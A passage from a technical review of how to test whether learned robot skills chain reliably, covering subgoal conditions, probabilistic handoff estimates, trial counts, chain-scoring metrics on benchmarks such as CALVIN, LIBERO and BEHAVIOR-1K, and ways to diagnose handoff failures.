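They applied this to a two-armed robot that moved a bottle between a cooler and a cupboard. The robot needs both grippers free to open the cupboard, so a plan to pick up the bottle from the open cooler, drive to the cupboard and open it fails. After the first skill, the robot is at the cooler, holding the bottle, and the cupboard is closed. Driving changes only the robot's position, so the image after driving is the set of states in which the robot is at the cupboard, holding the bottle, and the cupboard is closed. These states are outside the opening skill's initiation set. A tester who had checked driving followed by opening with empty grippers would have passed the pair.

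The robot learned its model from 167 skill executions, and a standard planner then found an order of skills that worked. The robot opened the cooler, drove to the cupboard, switched off a light that interfered with its camera, and opened the cupboard before going back for the bottle.

For skills like these, a pairwise test has to vary the state variables that the first skill doesn't change. The driving skill needs testing with full and empty grippers, even though it drives equally well with both. In *Active Exploration for Learning Symbolic Representations*, Andersen and Konidaris (2017) find a skill's mask, the set of variables it changes, by comparing the state before and after each run. They count a variable as changed only if it moved by more than a threshold, which screens out small random noise. The mask can also depend on the starting state. In the playroom, moving the eye changes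 the perceived light level only when the light is on, so that skill also needs splitting.

### Whether the subgoal condition is too strict

Silver, Athalye and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning*, argue that planners should not rely on the subgoal condition. In one of their simulated environments, a robot presses buttons with its gripper or with a stick. A symbolic planner represents "holding the stick" as a single outcome, but the best grip depends on what the robot must do next. The robot should hold the stick lower to reach a distant button, and higher if the stick's holder blocks a low grip. A skill that always produces the same grip satisfies the subgoal condition but will fail some of these tasks.

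Silver and colleagues' skills can therefore aim for many end states. The planner proposes one, simulates the skill to see whether it reaches it, and moves on to the next skill. If a later step fails, the planner goes back and proposes another end state. Silver and colleagues tested this in four environments, with 50 tasks and ten random seeds in each. When they allowed only one proposal per step, the robot solved fewer tasks in all four.

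They found evidence of two causes. Some skills never finished when given certain target states, and others finished in a state from which the robot could not complete the task. Only the second is evidence against the subgoal condition, and the comparison does not show how much each contributed. The method also needs an exact simulator for planning and a set of symbols supplied in advance.

Konidaris and colleagues had already acknowledged in 2018 that some skills break the strong condition, such as a grasp whose final hand position depends on the height of a shelf. They expected the weak condition to hold in many cases, especially for skills with small images. They also suggested adding a low-level planner that can make the high-level one backtrack, which is close to what Silver and colleagues built. In 2022, James and colleagues called subgoal skills "not overly restrictive", because the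 term covers any skill that reliably reaches some set of states, and pointed out that splitting can often handle skills that don't.

*Learning Symbolic Representations for Planning with Parameterized Skills*, by Ames, Thackston and Konidaris, predates this objection but addresses it more directly. It studies skills with an adjustable setting, such as the firing angle of a catapult. The subgoal condition has to hold only within a range of settings, so a skill can have a different effect in each range. The planner picks the setting that gives the next skill the best chance of starting. This would solve the problem with the stick if the grip mattered only to the next skill. But the robot may press several buttons with the same grip, and a grip that suits the first button may be wrong for the third. In that case, considering only the next skill is not enough, and the backtracking planner has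 the advantage.

Many discovered skills have no setting to adjust, so for a tester the dispute is mostly about whether the condition holds for the skills at hand. To check, the tester runs B then C, with B starting from its usual states, and then runs A, B and C in order. If C's success rate differs clearly between the two sequences, B's starting state affects what can follow it, and B needs to be split. Twenty skills form 6,840 ordered triples of different skills, so it makes sense to reserve this test for skills whose recorded end states vary with their starting states.

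### Replacing certainty with probability

Few learned skills would pass a test that requires certainty. In *Symbol Acquisition for Probabilistic High-Level Planning*, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez consider a set-based framework unlikely to work on real problems, because learned sets are never exact and every real plan has some chance of failing. The 2018 paper develops their probabilistic alternative in full.

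The set of possible start states becomes a probability distribution, Z, which gives more weight to the more likely states. The initiation set becomes a function that gives, for each state s, the probability that the skill can start there. The chance that skill o can run is then the average of this function over the states in which the previous skill stopped:

e = ∫ P(s ∈ Iₒ) Z(s) ds

The image becomes a distribution as well:

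Im(Z, o)(s′) = ∫ P(s′ | s, o) P(s ∈ Iₒ) Z(s) ds / e

Dividing by e restricts the image to runs in which the skill could start. The probability that the agent can run the whole plan is e₁ × e₂ × … × eₙ, where each factor is conditional on all the earlier skills having run.

In this theory, a skill either can or cannot start from a given state, and the probability reflects the agent's uncertainty about states it has not tried. A tester can instead use the skill's chance of success from each state and include only successful runs in the image. The product is then the probability that the whole chain succeeds.

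Suppose skill A succeeds 95% of the time, and skill B succeeds 96% of the time from its usual starting states. When A succeeds, 60% of its end states are ones from which B also succeeds 96% of the time. From the other 40%, B succeeds only 10% of the time.

| Where A stops | Share of A's successes | B's success rate from there | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where B works well | 60% | 96% | 0.576 |
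| Elsewhere | 40% | 10% | 0.040 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.616 |

B's in-chain success rate is 0.616, so the chain succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.616 = 0.585. Multiplying the two isolated scores gives 0.95 × 0.96 = 0.912, which is far too high. The strict plan graph would have no edge from A to B, since many of A's end states lie outside the region where B works well, while a test for mere overlap would accept the pair. Neither result shows that the handoff works about three times in five.

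The example also shows why the image needs updating before a third skill runs. Only 60% of B's starts are in the good region, but 94% of its successes begin there (0.576 out of 0.616). If where B ends depends on where it starts, the third skill will mostly start from the end states of runs that began in that region.

When the subgoal condition holds, the agent can skip this updating. Andersen and Konidaris describe a table, G, that stores for each ordered pair the probability that the second skill can run straight after the first:

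G(i, j) = ∫ P(s ∈ Iⱼ) Eff(i)(s) ds

Eff(i) is the distribution of states in which skill i stops. The probability of a plan is the probability that its first skill can start, multiplied by the entry for each consecutive pair of skills. In the probabilistic version of the weak condition, the entry for any following skill is the same regardless of the state in which skill i started.

Rounding these probabilities can make a plan look more reliable than it is. In the Treasure Game, Konidaris and colleagues removed rules with an estimated chance of running below 5% and treated those above 95% as certain. The shortest plan that solves the game has 42 steps. If each step had an independent 96% chance of being able to run, all 42 would run only 18% of the time, but a planner using the rounded values would calculate a probability of 100%.

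### How many handoffs to run

To measure a handoff, the tester runs A until it stops, discards the run if A failed, and otherwise runs B from the exact state A left. Suppose B succeeds in all 60 such trials. If the true failure rate were f, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − f)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when f is 0.049, so the upper limit on the failure rate is about 5% at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 trials without a failure. A single failure in 60 trials would raise it from 5% to nearly 8%. No number of trials can prove strict inclusion, because A could still end in a state that none of the trials produced.

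Twenty skills have 400 ordered pairs, counting a skill followed by itself, so testing each pair 60 times takes 24,000 trials. The tester can save some work by storing the full simulator state at the end of each successful run. Sixty stored states per skill, or 1,200 in all, are then enough to test every possible successor. Each skill's 60 states need to come from separate runs, because running B 60 times from one state measures B's success only from that state.

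Stopping early saves much more. A handoff that fails half the time takes two trials, on average, to produce its first failure. If 40 of the 400 pairs always work and the other 360 fail half the time, a tester who drops each pair at its first failure needs about 3,100 trials. Early stopping suits a pass-or-fail test but not estimating a probability. For a handoff like the one in the worked example, 100 trials give a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

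With so many pairs, some will pass by luck. If all 400 each had a true failure rate of 5%, about 18 would get through 60 trials without a failure. Fresh trials are therefore worthwhile for any pair that an important plan depends on.

### Choosing which pairs to test

The tester can use data from the single-skill tests for a quick first screen. For each pair, the tester averages the second skill's estimated chance of success over the recorded end states of the first. Pairs with an average near zero need only a few trials to confirm that they fail. The others need full testing, since the estimates may be poor in states where the second skill has rarely started.

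The tester also needs to know how far to trust these predictions. James, Rosman and Konidaris (2018), in *Learning to Plan with Portable Symbols*, scored their learned models on 100 recorded two-step plans for each of seven game levels, accepting a model once the average probability it gave those plans exceeded 0.75. If all the recorded plans had run successfully, as seems likely, a model that predicted success for every handoff would get a perfect score. A better check would include handoffs known to fail.

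A handoff that appears in most of the plans for the intended tasks deserves more trials than one that appears in none, particularly if the tasks cannot be done without it. Results for other pairs are little help, because C may not be able to follow A directly even if B can follow A and C can follow B. *SkillDAG* (2026) makes a similar point about skill libraries for language-model agents. It counts two skills as composing if tasks that use both succeed clearly more often than either skill does alone. By this criterion, A may not compose with C even if A composes with B and B composes with C.

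Records of past use can also suggest pairs. *SE-GoS* (2026), which describes another skill library for language-model agents, proposes a dependency between two skills only if the agent used them in that order in a successful trial and the outputs of the first sufficiently match the inputs of the second. The library's 1,000 skills form about a million ordered pairs, but only 68 met the first condition, based on 22 successful trials out of 87. None of the 68 met the second, mainly because about two thirds of the skills had no recorded inputs or outputs. Past use is a good way to find promising pairs, but it cannot reveal useful pairs that the controller has never tried.

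Andersen and Konidaris let the agent choose its own tests. Their agent keeps a probability distribution over possible models of where each of its skills can start and where it ends. It searches for the sequence of skills it expects to reduce its uncertainty most, runs the next skill, and updates the distribution. In the Treasure Game and a game based on Asteroids, this needed less data than random or greedy exploration. The method counts uncertainty about any part of the model, including handoffs between skills that no task requires, so someone testing skills for particular tasks would do better to count only the uncertainty that affects plans for those tasks.

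## Running and scoring long chains

Tests of pairs and triples can miss losses that build up over many skills. To find these, the tester runs whole chains without resetting between skills and records how far each run gets. The score depends on the skills and also on who chooses their order, how long the chain is, and what the agent is allowed to do after a failure.

### Setting up the test

A fixed script is the simplest high-level controller, since it always calls the same skills in the same order. If the script suits the situation, the controller's choices can't be the cause of a failed run. *Skill Transformer* (Huang, Batra and colleagues, 2023) tested skills for moving an object around a simulated house. The script was to drive to the object, pick it up, drive to the goal and put it down. In unfamiliar houses, one set of skills completed 53% of episodes when the object and the goal were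 both in the open, but none when either was inside a closed drawer or fridge, because the script never opened anything. With the correct script for each episode, taken from the simulator, the skills completed 12.7% of episodes with one closed container. The skills were therefore weak too, but the wrong script had hidden this.

A planner orders skills using a model of what each one needs and changes, so its score also depends on that model. *DeCo* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, to plan for robot policies trained on demonstrations. On ten tasks that need only one skill, a policy called RVT-2 succeeded 91.8% of the time with the correct instruction and 86.8% when the planner chose the instructions. Part of the drop came from the planner choosing skills that the task didn't need. Single-skill tasks are an easy way to measure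 a planner's own errors before running chains.

A learned controller can avoid bad handoffs by not picking the skills that cause them. A good score then means the agent can do the task with this set of skills, though it may be using only two or three of them. The tester should therefore record how often the controller picks each skill.

A chain also needs a rule for when each skill ends. In *Long-horizon Compositional Manipulation via Meta-Network Dynamic Adaptation*, Bianchi, Amlal and colleagues (2026) compared three such rules on the same robot tasks. The success rate was 54% with perfect (oracle) detection of when a skill had finished, 50% with a learned detector and 38% with a fixed time for each skill. Bad timing may lower success by a similar amount for discovered skills with a fixed length.

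The best chain length is one where the methods under test don't all score near zero or all score near 100%. Skills that succeed 98% of the time in a chain complete five steps in 90% of runs and twenty steps in 67%, so a longer chain separates good methods better. For skills that work half the time, five steps is already too many. Ten skills can form 100,000 different sequences of five if skills can repeat, so the tester has to run a sample of them.

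An agent trained on the test sequences may have learned each one as a whole, so testing whether separately learned skills can combine requires skill orders that were absent from training. The performance gap between seen and unseen orders roughly measures how much the agent relies on familiar sequences.

Retries can change a score substantially. A skill that succeeds 60% of the time succeeds 84% of the time with one retry, if the attempts are independent. A chain of five such skills then succeeds 42% of the time instead of 8%. In practice, a failed attempt may knock the object onto the floor, making a second try less likely to work. A test without retries measures how reliable the skills are. Allowing retries also tests whether the agent notices failures and can recover from them, so it makes sense to run both versions.

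Huang and colleagues tested recovery by closing a drawer after the robot had opened it. When the robot ran its skills in the correct scripted order, without repeating any, it picked up the object in 24% of undisturbed episodes and 0.5% of disturbed ones. With Skill Transformer, a single network that predicts at every step which skill should be active, the success rate fell only from 26.8% to 19.5%. *Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition* describes a planner that checks whether each skill has had its intended effect and replans if not. The paper shows the planner reopening a door that closed midway through a run, but gives no success rate for such recoveries.

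A time limit can apply to each skill or to the whole chain. With a limit on the whole chain, a slow first skill can leave too little time for the last one, which then looks like the cause of the failure. Other budgets have the same effect. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026), a model that controls a robot by reasoning in text succeeded in 53.2% of episodes on a set of long tasks. A third of all episodes on that set ended because the model used up its token budget, which could account for most of the failures.

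### What each score leaves out

Suppose a chain has N skills, and let Sₖ be the share of runs that complete at least the first k in a row. Four scores are common.

- Full-chain success is S_N, the share of runs that complete every skill.
- The average number of steps completed in a row is S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N. *MAST-VLA* (2026) gives this formula for chains of five.
- The share of a reference plan completed is the number of the plan's steps that the agent achieved, divided by the length of the plan. Unlike the average number of steps in a row, it can count steps achieved after an earlier one failed.
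- In-chain success at position k is Sₖ / Sₖ₋₁, where S₀ is 1.

As with the plan probabilities earlier, multiplying the in-chain rates for all positions gives full-chain success exactly, even if the skills don't succeed independently.

Full-chain success gives the same score to a run that fails at the first skill and one that fails at the last. The average number of steps completed distinguishes them, but it gives early skills more weight because a failure at the first step also prevents all later ones from being completed. Neither score shows which skill failed.

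Scoring the share of a plan completed gives credit for partial progress, which helps when almost no run finishes, but two methods can earn the same credit in very different ways. The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition in simulated housework, uses a related measure called the Q-score, the fraction of a task's goal conditions that hold. In results from *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), one system had a Q-score of 0.70 both for spraying fruit trees and for tidying a bathroom, but it fully completed the first task in seven of ten runs and the second in two. A score based on a reference plan can also be too low for an agent that reaches the goal by a different route.

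In-chain success by position is the most informative of the four, but it counts only the runs that reached each position, and those may have been the easy ones. Suppose half of the starting layouts are easy and every skill always succeeds in them, while in the other half every skill succeeds 80% of the time. In-chain success is 90% at the first position. By the fifth, 71% of the surviving runs have easy layouts, so in-chain success has risen to 94% even though no skill has become better at following another. In a real test, the same effect could hide a bad handoff. Reporting the rates separately for each kind of starting layout would reveal it, if the tester recorded the layouts.

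Fewer runs also reach the later skills in a chain. Bianchi and colleagues ran chains of three skills 30 times on a real robot arm. About 16 runs completed the second skill and 8 completed the third, so the third skill succeeded in about 50% of the runs that reached it, with a standard error of roughly 12 percentage points.

### Five skills at 90%

If five skills that each succeed 90% of the time alone kept that rate in a chain, the full chain would succeed 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and the agent would complete 3.69 steps on average. The table compares this with two chains that do worse. In one, the success rate falls a little at every position. In the other, every skill keeps its 90% rate except the fourth, which succeeds only 38% of the time after the third.

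| Position | Carried over: in-chain | Carried over: reached | Steady loss: in-chain | Steady loss: reached | One bad handoff: in-chain | One bad handoff: reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 81% | 85% | 77% | 90% | 81% |
| 3 | 90% | 73% | 78% | 60% | 90% | 73% |
| 4 | 90% | 66% | 70% | 42% | 38% | 28% |
| 5 | 90% | 59% | 60% | 25% | 90% | 25% |
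| Average steps | | 3.69 | | 2.93 | | 2.97 |

("Reached" is the share of runs that complete every skill up to and including that position.)

Both of the worse chains finish 25% of the time, and their average lengths differ by only 0.04 steps. With 100 runs each, you can't distinguish them by either score, but their in-chain rates clearly differ. In the first chain, the success rate falls further with each skill, perhaps because each one leaves the robot or the scene slightly further from what the next one needs. The second chain has one weak handoff, and restoring it to 90% would bring the whole chain back to 59%.

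This reading assumes that the same skills always appear in the same positions. If a benchmark draws a different sequence for each run, harder tasks may come up more often later in the sequence. Running the skills in several orders and breaking down success by skill and position would separate the two explanations.

### The main test beds

In an ant maze like the one described earlier, the agent must learn both to control the robot's legs and to find the way. Agents are usually scored on whether the robot reaches the goal, which is full-chain success. Of the test beds here, ant mazes are the closest to skill discovery, since the agent can learn from its own exploration. Bagaria and colleagues' agents solved their maze reliably in 2023, so a maze of that difficulty does little to distinguish between good methods. Scores from different ant mazes aren't comparable, because the layout, the time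 limit and what the agent can observe all vary.

*CALVIN* (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2021) measures how many instructions a robot arm completes in a row. It defines 34 tasks at a desk, such as opening a drawer or lifting a red block, and selects 1,000 feasible chains of five tasks. The robot gets the next instruction only after it completes the current one, and it has 360 time steps, or 12 seconds, for each. In the hardest version, the robot trains in three rooms and is tested in a fourth with different textures and desk layout.

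The best baseline that Mees and colleagues tested succeeded on 53.9% of single tasks. At that rate, about 4.5% of chains would reach the end, but only 0.08% did. Within chains, it succeeded on 49% of tasks at the first position and 26% at the second, so the largest drop came as soon as the robot had to start from where another task had left it. Mees and colleagues also noticed that performance depended heavily on the robot's initial position. Handoffs probably don't explain the whole drop, because the mix of tasks also differs by position. For example, placing an object requires the robot to be holding it, so that task can't come first in a chain.

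Scores have since risen a great deal. In the version with an unfamiliar room, *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) reports an average of 4.75 steps for its model and 4.53 for the earlier FLOWER. Bianchi and colleagues report 4.58 for SPELL, which gives the robot's policy a small adjustment for each skill and switches between adjustments during the chain. The published figures give the following in-chain rates.

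| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOWER | 99% | 96% | 95% | 94% | 92% | 78% |
| SPELL | 98% | 96% | 98% | 97% | 97% | 86% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 100% | 98% | 98% | 96% | 95% | 88% |

FLOWER and SPELL differ by only 0.05 steps on average, but SPELL finishes the chain eight percentage points more often. FLOWER's in-chain success declines at every position, while SPELL's hardly changes after the first position.

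Methods still score differently on CALVIN, particularly at the fifth position, though the best models now have little room to improve. *EquiVLA* (2026) raised one model's fifth-position score from 48.5% to 64.3% by building rotational symmetry into it. This was on the easier version of the test, in which the robot also trains in the room used for testing. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a model that completed the first task in 88.9% of chains and all five in 57.1%. If it had succeeded 88.9% of the time at every position, it would have completed all five in 55.5% of chains. There is therefore no sign that handoffs lowered its success rate overall, and better single skills would probably help it more than better handoffs.

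LIBERO is a set of 130 tabletop tasks for a robot arm, including ten long tasks known as LIBERO-Long or LIBERO-10. Most of the ten are chains of two or more stages, and the standard score is the share of attempts in which the robot completes every stage. *How Much of Your VLA is kNN* (Grachev, LaRocque and Moured, 2026) tested nine public vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Six of them scored between 90.8% and 96.2% on LIBERO-Long. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), six models' averages over the standard LIBERO tasks differed by at most 1.58 points, and the models differed most on the long tasks.

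These models trained on demonstrations of the same tasks, so they could score highly without composing skills. Grachev and colleagues also built a controller with no trained policy. It looks up moments in the demonstrations that resemble the current one and blends the actions that followed them. This controller completed 81.4% of LIBERO-Long episodes.

The long tasks become much harder when the demonstrations for them are left out of training. When Bianchi and colleagues left them out, SPELL succeeded 50% of the time on average, ranging from 100% on one task to zero on another. The model π0.5 succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 96.2% in Grachev and colleagues' test. The two tests differ in other ways, but the size of the gap suggests that familiarity with the tasks matters a great deal.

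Small changes to the test setup also separate the leading models again. The six that scored above 90% on LIBERO-Long scored from 57% to 85% when Grachev and colleagues varied conditions such as the camera angle, wording and layout. In *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), one change to the robot's hardware setup cut the LingBot-VA model's score on the long tasks from 95.0% to 36.4%. The evaluation code can matter too. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) found that one version of LeRobot, a software library for robot learning, skips a starting state after each success, so models that succeed at different times are tested from different starting states.

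FurnitureBench tests precise assembly. A robot arm has to grasp parts of small pieces of furniture, fit them together and screw them in place, and the usual score is the number of assembly phases it completes. A grasp at a slightly wrong angle counts as done but may make the next phase impossible, so the benchmark is a demanding test of handoffs between skills. Because trials on the real robot are slow, samples tend to be small.

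BEHAVIOR-1K covers simulated household activities that can take many minutes. According to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), the 2026 challenge used 100 of them, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal, with 200 human demonstrations of each. The time limit was 1.5 times the length of the average demonstration, down from twice the length in 2025. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) allows one run for each task instance, so entrants can't choose the best of several, but this rule doesn't stop the robot from retrying within a run.

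Robot Learning Collective's *winning behavior 1k challenge* gives the 2025 winner's Q-score as about 0.26. In 2026, the system in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* reached 0.62 on the first fifty tasks and fully completed 41.4% of its runs. The 2025 score comes from hidden task instances and the 2026 score from public ones, but the 2025 winner scored about the same on both, so most of the improvement is probably real. BEHAVIOR-1K still separates methods well. However, a system can earn high partial credit on a task it often fails to complete. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026) describes that year's second-place entry, which had Q-scores of about 0.9 for putting away toys in three sets of results but completed the task in only 40% to 50% of runs.

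DeCoBench, which Chen, Yin and colleagues introduced with DeCo, is the most direct test of composition in this group. The robot learns ten short skills, such as opening a drawer or sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, and then must perform 12 longer tasks that combine them in ways it has not practised. The researchers used the same planner with three policies.

| Policy | Single skills | Single skills, with planner | Unseen chains, with planner |
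|---|---|---|---|
| 3DDA | 98.0% | 96.0% | 21.5% |
| ARP | 94.7% | 91.7% | 58.1% |
| RVT-2 | 91.8% | 86.8% | 66.7% |

The policies' ranking on chains is the exact reverse of their ranking on single skills. The policy with the best single skills was by far the worst at chains, and the planner's errors on single skills are too small to explain this. The researchers found that 3DDA and ARP failed some chains even when the plan was right, because the scene looked different from anything in training. Three policies are too few to establish that better skills chain worse in general, but anyone choosing among these by single-skill score would have picked the worst one for chains. The benchmark also separated these methods easily, with a spread of 45 points.

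### Using these benchmarks for discovered skills

Apart from the ant mazes, these test beds mostly score policies that learned from human or scripted demonstrations, so their scores are weak evidence of how discovered skills would do. CALVIN's training data, for instance, comes from people who played with the desk for hours without stopping, so it contains many natural transitions between tasks. If a discovery method resets the agent before every skill, its training data has no such transitions, and its skills will probably chain worse.

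The scoring rules carry over more easily. A discovered skill has no name, so the tester can't give it CALVIN's instructions, but the simulator can detect which of the 34 tasks was completed by comparing the state before and after. The tester can run each discovered skill from many states, record which tasks it tends to accomplish, and use that record to write a script for each chain. If no skill accomplishes a task, every chain that includes that task will fail, and the tester should report these failures separately from handoff failures.

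BEHAVIOR-1K's goal conditions can also score an agent regardless of how it learned. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) tested agents on six of the household tasks without showing them any demonstrated actions. The agents had 128 episodes to explore each task, and they were given a description of it and a series of pictures of someone completing it. This is still easier than reward-free discovery, because the agents knew the task while they explored.

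### Controls

A low chain score could come from bad handoffs or unreliable skills. To tell which, the tester runs the same skills in the same order but resets the simulator to a clean state before each one. A clean state keeps the result the previous skill was meant to achieve, such as an open drawer, and puts everything else where the next skill usually starts. In the five-skill example, the score of the chain with steady loss should rise from 25% to about 59%, so handoffs would account for about 34 percentage points.

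A partial reset can narrow down the cause of a chain's failure. In their LIBERO test, Bianchi and colleagues returned the arm to a neutral position between skills but left the objects where they were. This improved success, so the arm's position was part of the problem. Scores with this reset aren't comparable with scores from unbroken chains, such as those in CALVIN.

The second control is a single policy that learns the whole task, which shows whether dividing the task into skills helped at all. Chen, Yin and colleagues trained RVT-2 directly on six of the 12 long DeCoBench tasks. On the other six, it succeeded 30.0% of the time, compared with 83.9% for the version that composed short skills. But the averages over all 12 tasks imply that on the six tasks it had trained on, the single policy did better, at about 75% to 49%. The short skills were worth having for new combinations and a handicap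 on familiar ones. (The composed version also had a planner and a module for moving safely between skills, so the training data may not explain the whole difference.)

This comparison is fair only if both sides had equal experience, which is hard to arrange. In Huang and colleagues' tests, a single policy trained by reinforcement learning never succeeded, even after 100 million steps. Skill Transformer succeeded 19.2% of the time in unfamiliar houses, but it learned from 10,000 demonstrations that separately trained skills had produced with the help of a planner. Its experience therefore includes the training of those skills.

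When comparing discovered skills with a single policy, the tester should count the steps spent on discovery as well as those spent training the controller. Suppose discovery takes 50 million steps and each new task takes another 2 million. If there is only one task, the single policy should get 52 million steps. If the same skills serve ten tasks, the total averages 7 million steps per task, so each task's single policy should get 7 million. Skills can do worse than a policy trained for 52 million steps but better than one trained for 7 million, so the report should give the number of tasks.

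The last control keeps the controller and replaces the skills with primitive actions, such as small movements of each joint. If the agent does as well without the skills, they contributed nothing. If it does worse, the reason may be only that it has to make more decisions. In a task of 1,000 steps, a controller with 50-step skills makes 20 choices, while one with primitive actions makes 1,000. The tester can check this by adding a version in which the agent repeats each primitive action the controller picks for 50 steps. The tester can conclude that the skills do more than reduce the number of decisions only if they also outperform this version.

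## Finding out why a chain breaks

A chain's scores show where runs stop but not why. To find the cause, the tester changes one thing at a time and runs the skill again.

### Clean starts and chained starts

The main comparison is between running a skill from its usual starting states (clean starts) and running it from the states the previous skill left after succeeding (chained starts). Everything else stays the same, including the policy, room, target object, time limit, stopping rule and success test. If the skill succeeds from 92% of clean starts and 55% of chained starts, the starting state accounts for the 37-point difference. The remaining 8 points of the 45% failure rate from chained starts would occur without any handoff.

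With 100 runs from each set, the standard error of that difference is about 6 points. Pairing the start states usually reduces it. For each stored handoff state, the tester builds a clean state with the same room and target object, so neither set has more of the harder rooms.

A skill that does badly from both clean and chained starts is weak, and work on the handoff won't help it much. A skill that does badly only from chained starts has a handoff problem, though the comparison doesn't show which part of the state causes it. If the skill does well from both but still fails in the full chain, the cause is probably something the test left out, such as the controller's choices. It could also be a change made several skills earlier, so the chained starts should come from runs of the whole chain, not just the preceding skill.

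Further comparisons narrow down the cause.

| Suspected cause | What the tester does | Evidence for this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Weak skill | Runs the skill from clean starts | Success is low even there |
| Wrong physical state | Returns one part of a chained state, such as the arm or a drawer, to its clean value | Success rises |
| Changed appearance | Changes only how a clean start looks, such as an object's colour | Success falls |
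| Wrong object | Counts actions on any object separately from actions on the intended one | The skill works, but on another object |
| Missed stop | Ends the skill as soon as the simulator shows that its goal holds | Later skills succeed more often |
| Bad choice by the controller | Replaces the controller with a correct script | The chain succeeds more often |

One failed run can have several causes, so the effects of these tests need not add up to the total loss.

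### Household tasks in BEHAVIOR-1K

In *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared clean and chained starts on simulated housework from BEHAVIOR-1K. They trained versions of the π0.5 model for six groups of skills, such as navigating, grasping and opening doors. In full runs, an agent called these skills in turn. Every 200 steps, a vision-language model used images from the robot's head and wrists to judge whether the current skill had succeeded. The agent then moved on, let the skill continue, or made a new plan.

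For the clean starts, the researchers restored the simulator to the moment when a human demonstrator began the same skill. These moments came from the same task instances as the full runs.

| Skill | Successes from clean starts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Navigate to an object | 27 of 35 | 77% |
| Pick up | 28 of 29 | 97% |
| Place in a container | 11 of 13 | 85% |
| Place on a surface | 6 of 6 | 100% |
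| Open a door | 7 of 7 | 100% |
| Close a door | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| Turn on a switch | 7 of 8 | 88% |

The full runs covered ten tasks, with three instances of each. On average, a run completed 19.5% of its task's reference plan. Task averages ranged from 50% for turning on a radio, which takes four steps, to zero for hiding Easter eggs, which takes twelve.

Long plans would often fail even if handoffs caused no failures, so the real runs should be compared with what the clean-start rates predict. The skills other than navigation succeeded in 63 of 69 clean runs, or 91%. If each plan alternated navigation with one of these skills, every skill kept its clean-start rate, and the run ended at the first failure, plans of the same lengths as the ten reference plans would be about 38% complete on average. The real runs got half as far, even though the agent could retry. Composition therefore seems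 to have reduced completion substantially, but much less than comparing 19.5% with 97% would suggest.

Rui and colleagues then sorted 130 failed skill attempts from one round of ten runs, using the reasons the vision-language model gave for its verdicts. In 58 attempts, the robot reached the object but mishandled it. Of these, 31 were grasps that didn't close or hold, 15 were handles or switches that didn't move, and 12 were misplaced objects. In 37 attempts, the robot couldn't see its target or went for the wrong one. In the remaining 35, navigation stopped too far away for the next skill to begin.

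The researchers treat all of these as cases where a skill that works from a clean start fails in a chain. Their figures support this better for handling objects than for navigation. At the clean-start failure rates, about 23 of the 99 navigation attempts in that round would have failed, as would about 12 of the 133 attempts at other skills. But there were 58 handling failures alone. Some of those 58 were probably repeated attempts from the same bad position, which would make the number of separate breakdowns smaller.

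The researchers also tested two versions of the navigation check on the same ten task instances with the same skills. The looser version accepted any arrival in the target's area, while the stricter one required the target to be within arm's reach.

| | Reached the area | Within arm's reach |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation attempts | 74 | 99 |
| Failures: stopped too far away | 23 | 35 |
| Failures: target not found | 31 | 37 |
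| Failures: object mishandled | 61 | 58 |
| Tasks completed | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The stricter check found 12 more cases in which the robot had stopped too far away, and it sent the robot back to try again. The robot could then finish the radio task, because it could work the switch only from close up. But the number of handling failures hardly changed, so most of the failed grasps had some cause other than distance. Each task was run only once under each check, so the extra completed task could also be luck.

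Some skills in the study had very few clean runs, and six successes in six runs are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 39%. The study also measured success differently in the two settings. A vision-language model judged the clean runs and people reviewed its decisions, while one person scored progress in the full runs from video and gave no credit for valid alternative plans. Stricter scoring of the full runs may therefore explain part of the gap.

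The causes are less certain than the overall gap. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the model's failure verdicts without seeing the verdicts, and they confirmed 20 of 21. They didn't check the reasons it gave or the attempts it passed. In one run of the Easter egg task, the system logged 9 of 23 attempts as successful, but the human scorer credited no completed steps in any run of that task. Those nine may have been steps outside the reference plan. If instead the model passed attempts that had failed, the record would show an earlier skill's failure as the next skill's. Restoring a clean state mid-run would have tested the causes directly, but the researchers' setup didn't allow it.

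### Changing the robot's position

A tester can also begin with a clean state and disturb one part of it. Wei, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ManiUnit*, did this for 21 types of manipulation skill, again from BEHAVIOR-1K. For each type, they restored 20 moments from human demonstrations and made two variants of each moment, one with the robot's base moved and one with some of its arm or torso joints changed. The scene, instruction and goal stayed the same, and the robot still held any object that was already in its hand.

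Two models succeeded from 60.1% and 63.5% of the original states. Moving the base lowered these rates to 51.2% and 51.3%, and changing the joints lowered them to 26.5% and 28.2%. Each model's success rate therefore fell by more than half when the joints changed, although the skill was still possible from every start. On a smaller set of skills, π0.5's success rate fell less, from 80.0% to 53.0%. Wei and colleagues suggest that its earlier training on data from many robots helped.

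The researchers chose the size of these disturbances themselves, so the results show how sensitive the skills are to them, not how often a preceding skill causes them. To estimate the loss in a real chain, the tester would need to start each skill from positions where the preceding one actually stops. *MobiAgent* (2026) describes a case in which a robot completed one step of a rubbish-disposal task but finished with its arm in an unfamiliar pose. The next skill failed to bring the can over the opening of the bin, even though nothing had visibly gone wrong beforehand.

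### Changes that should not matter

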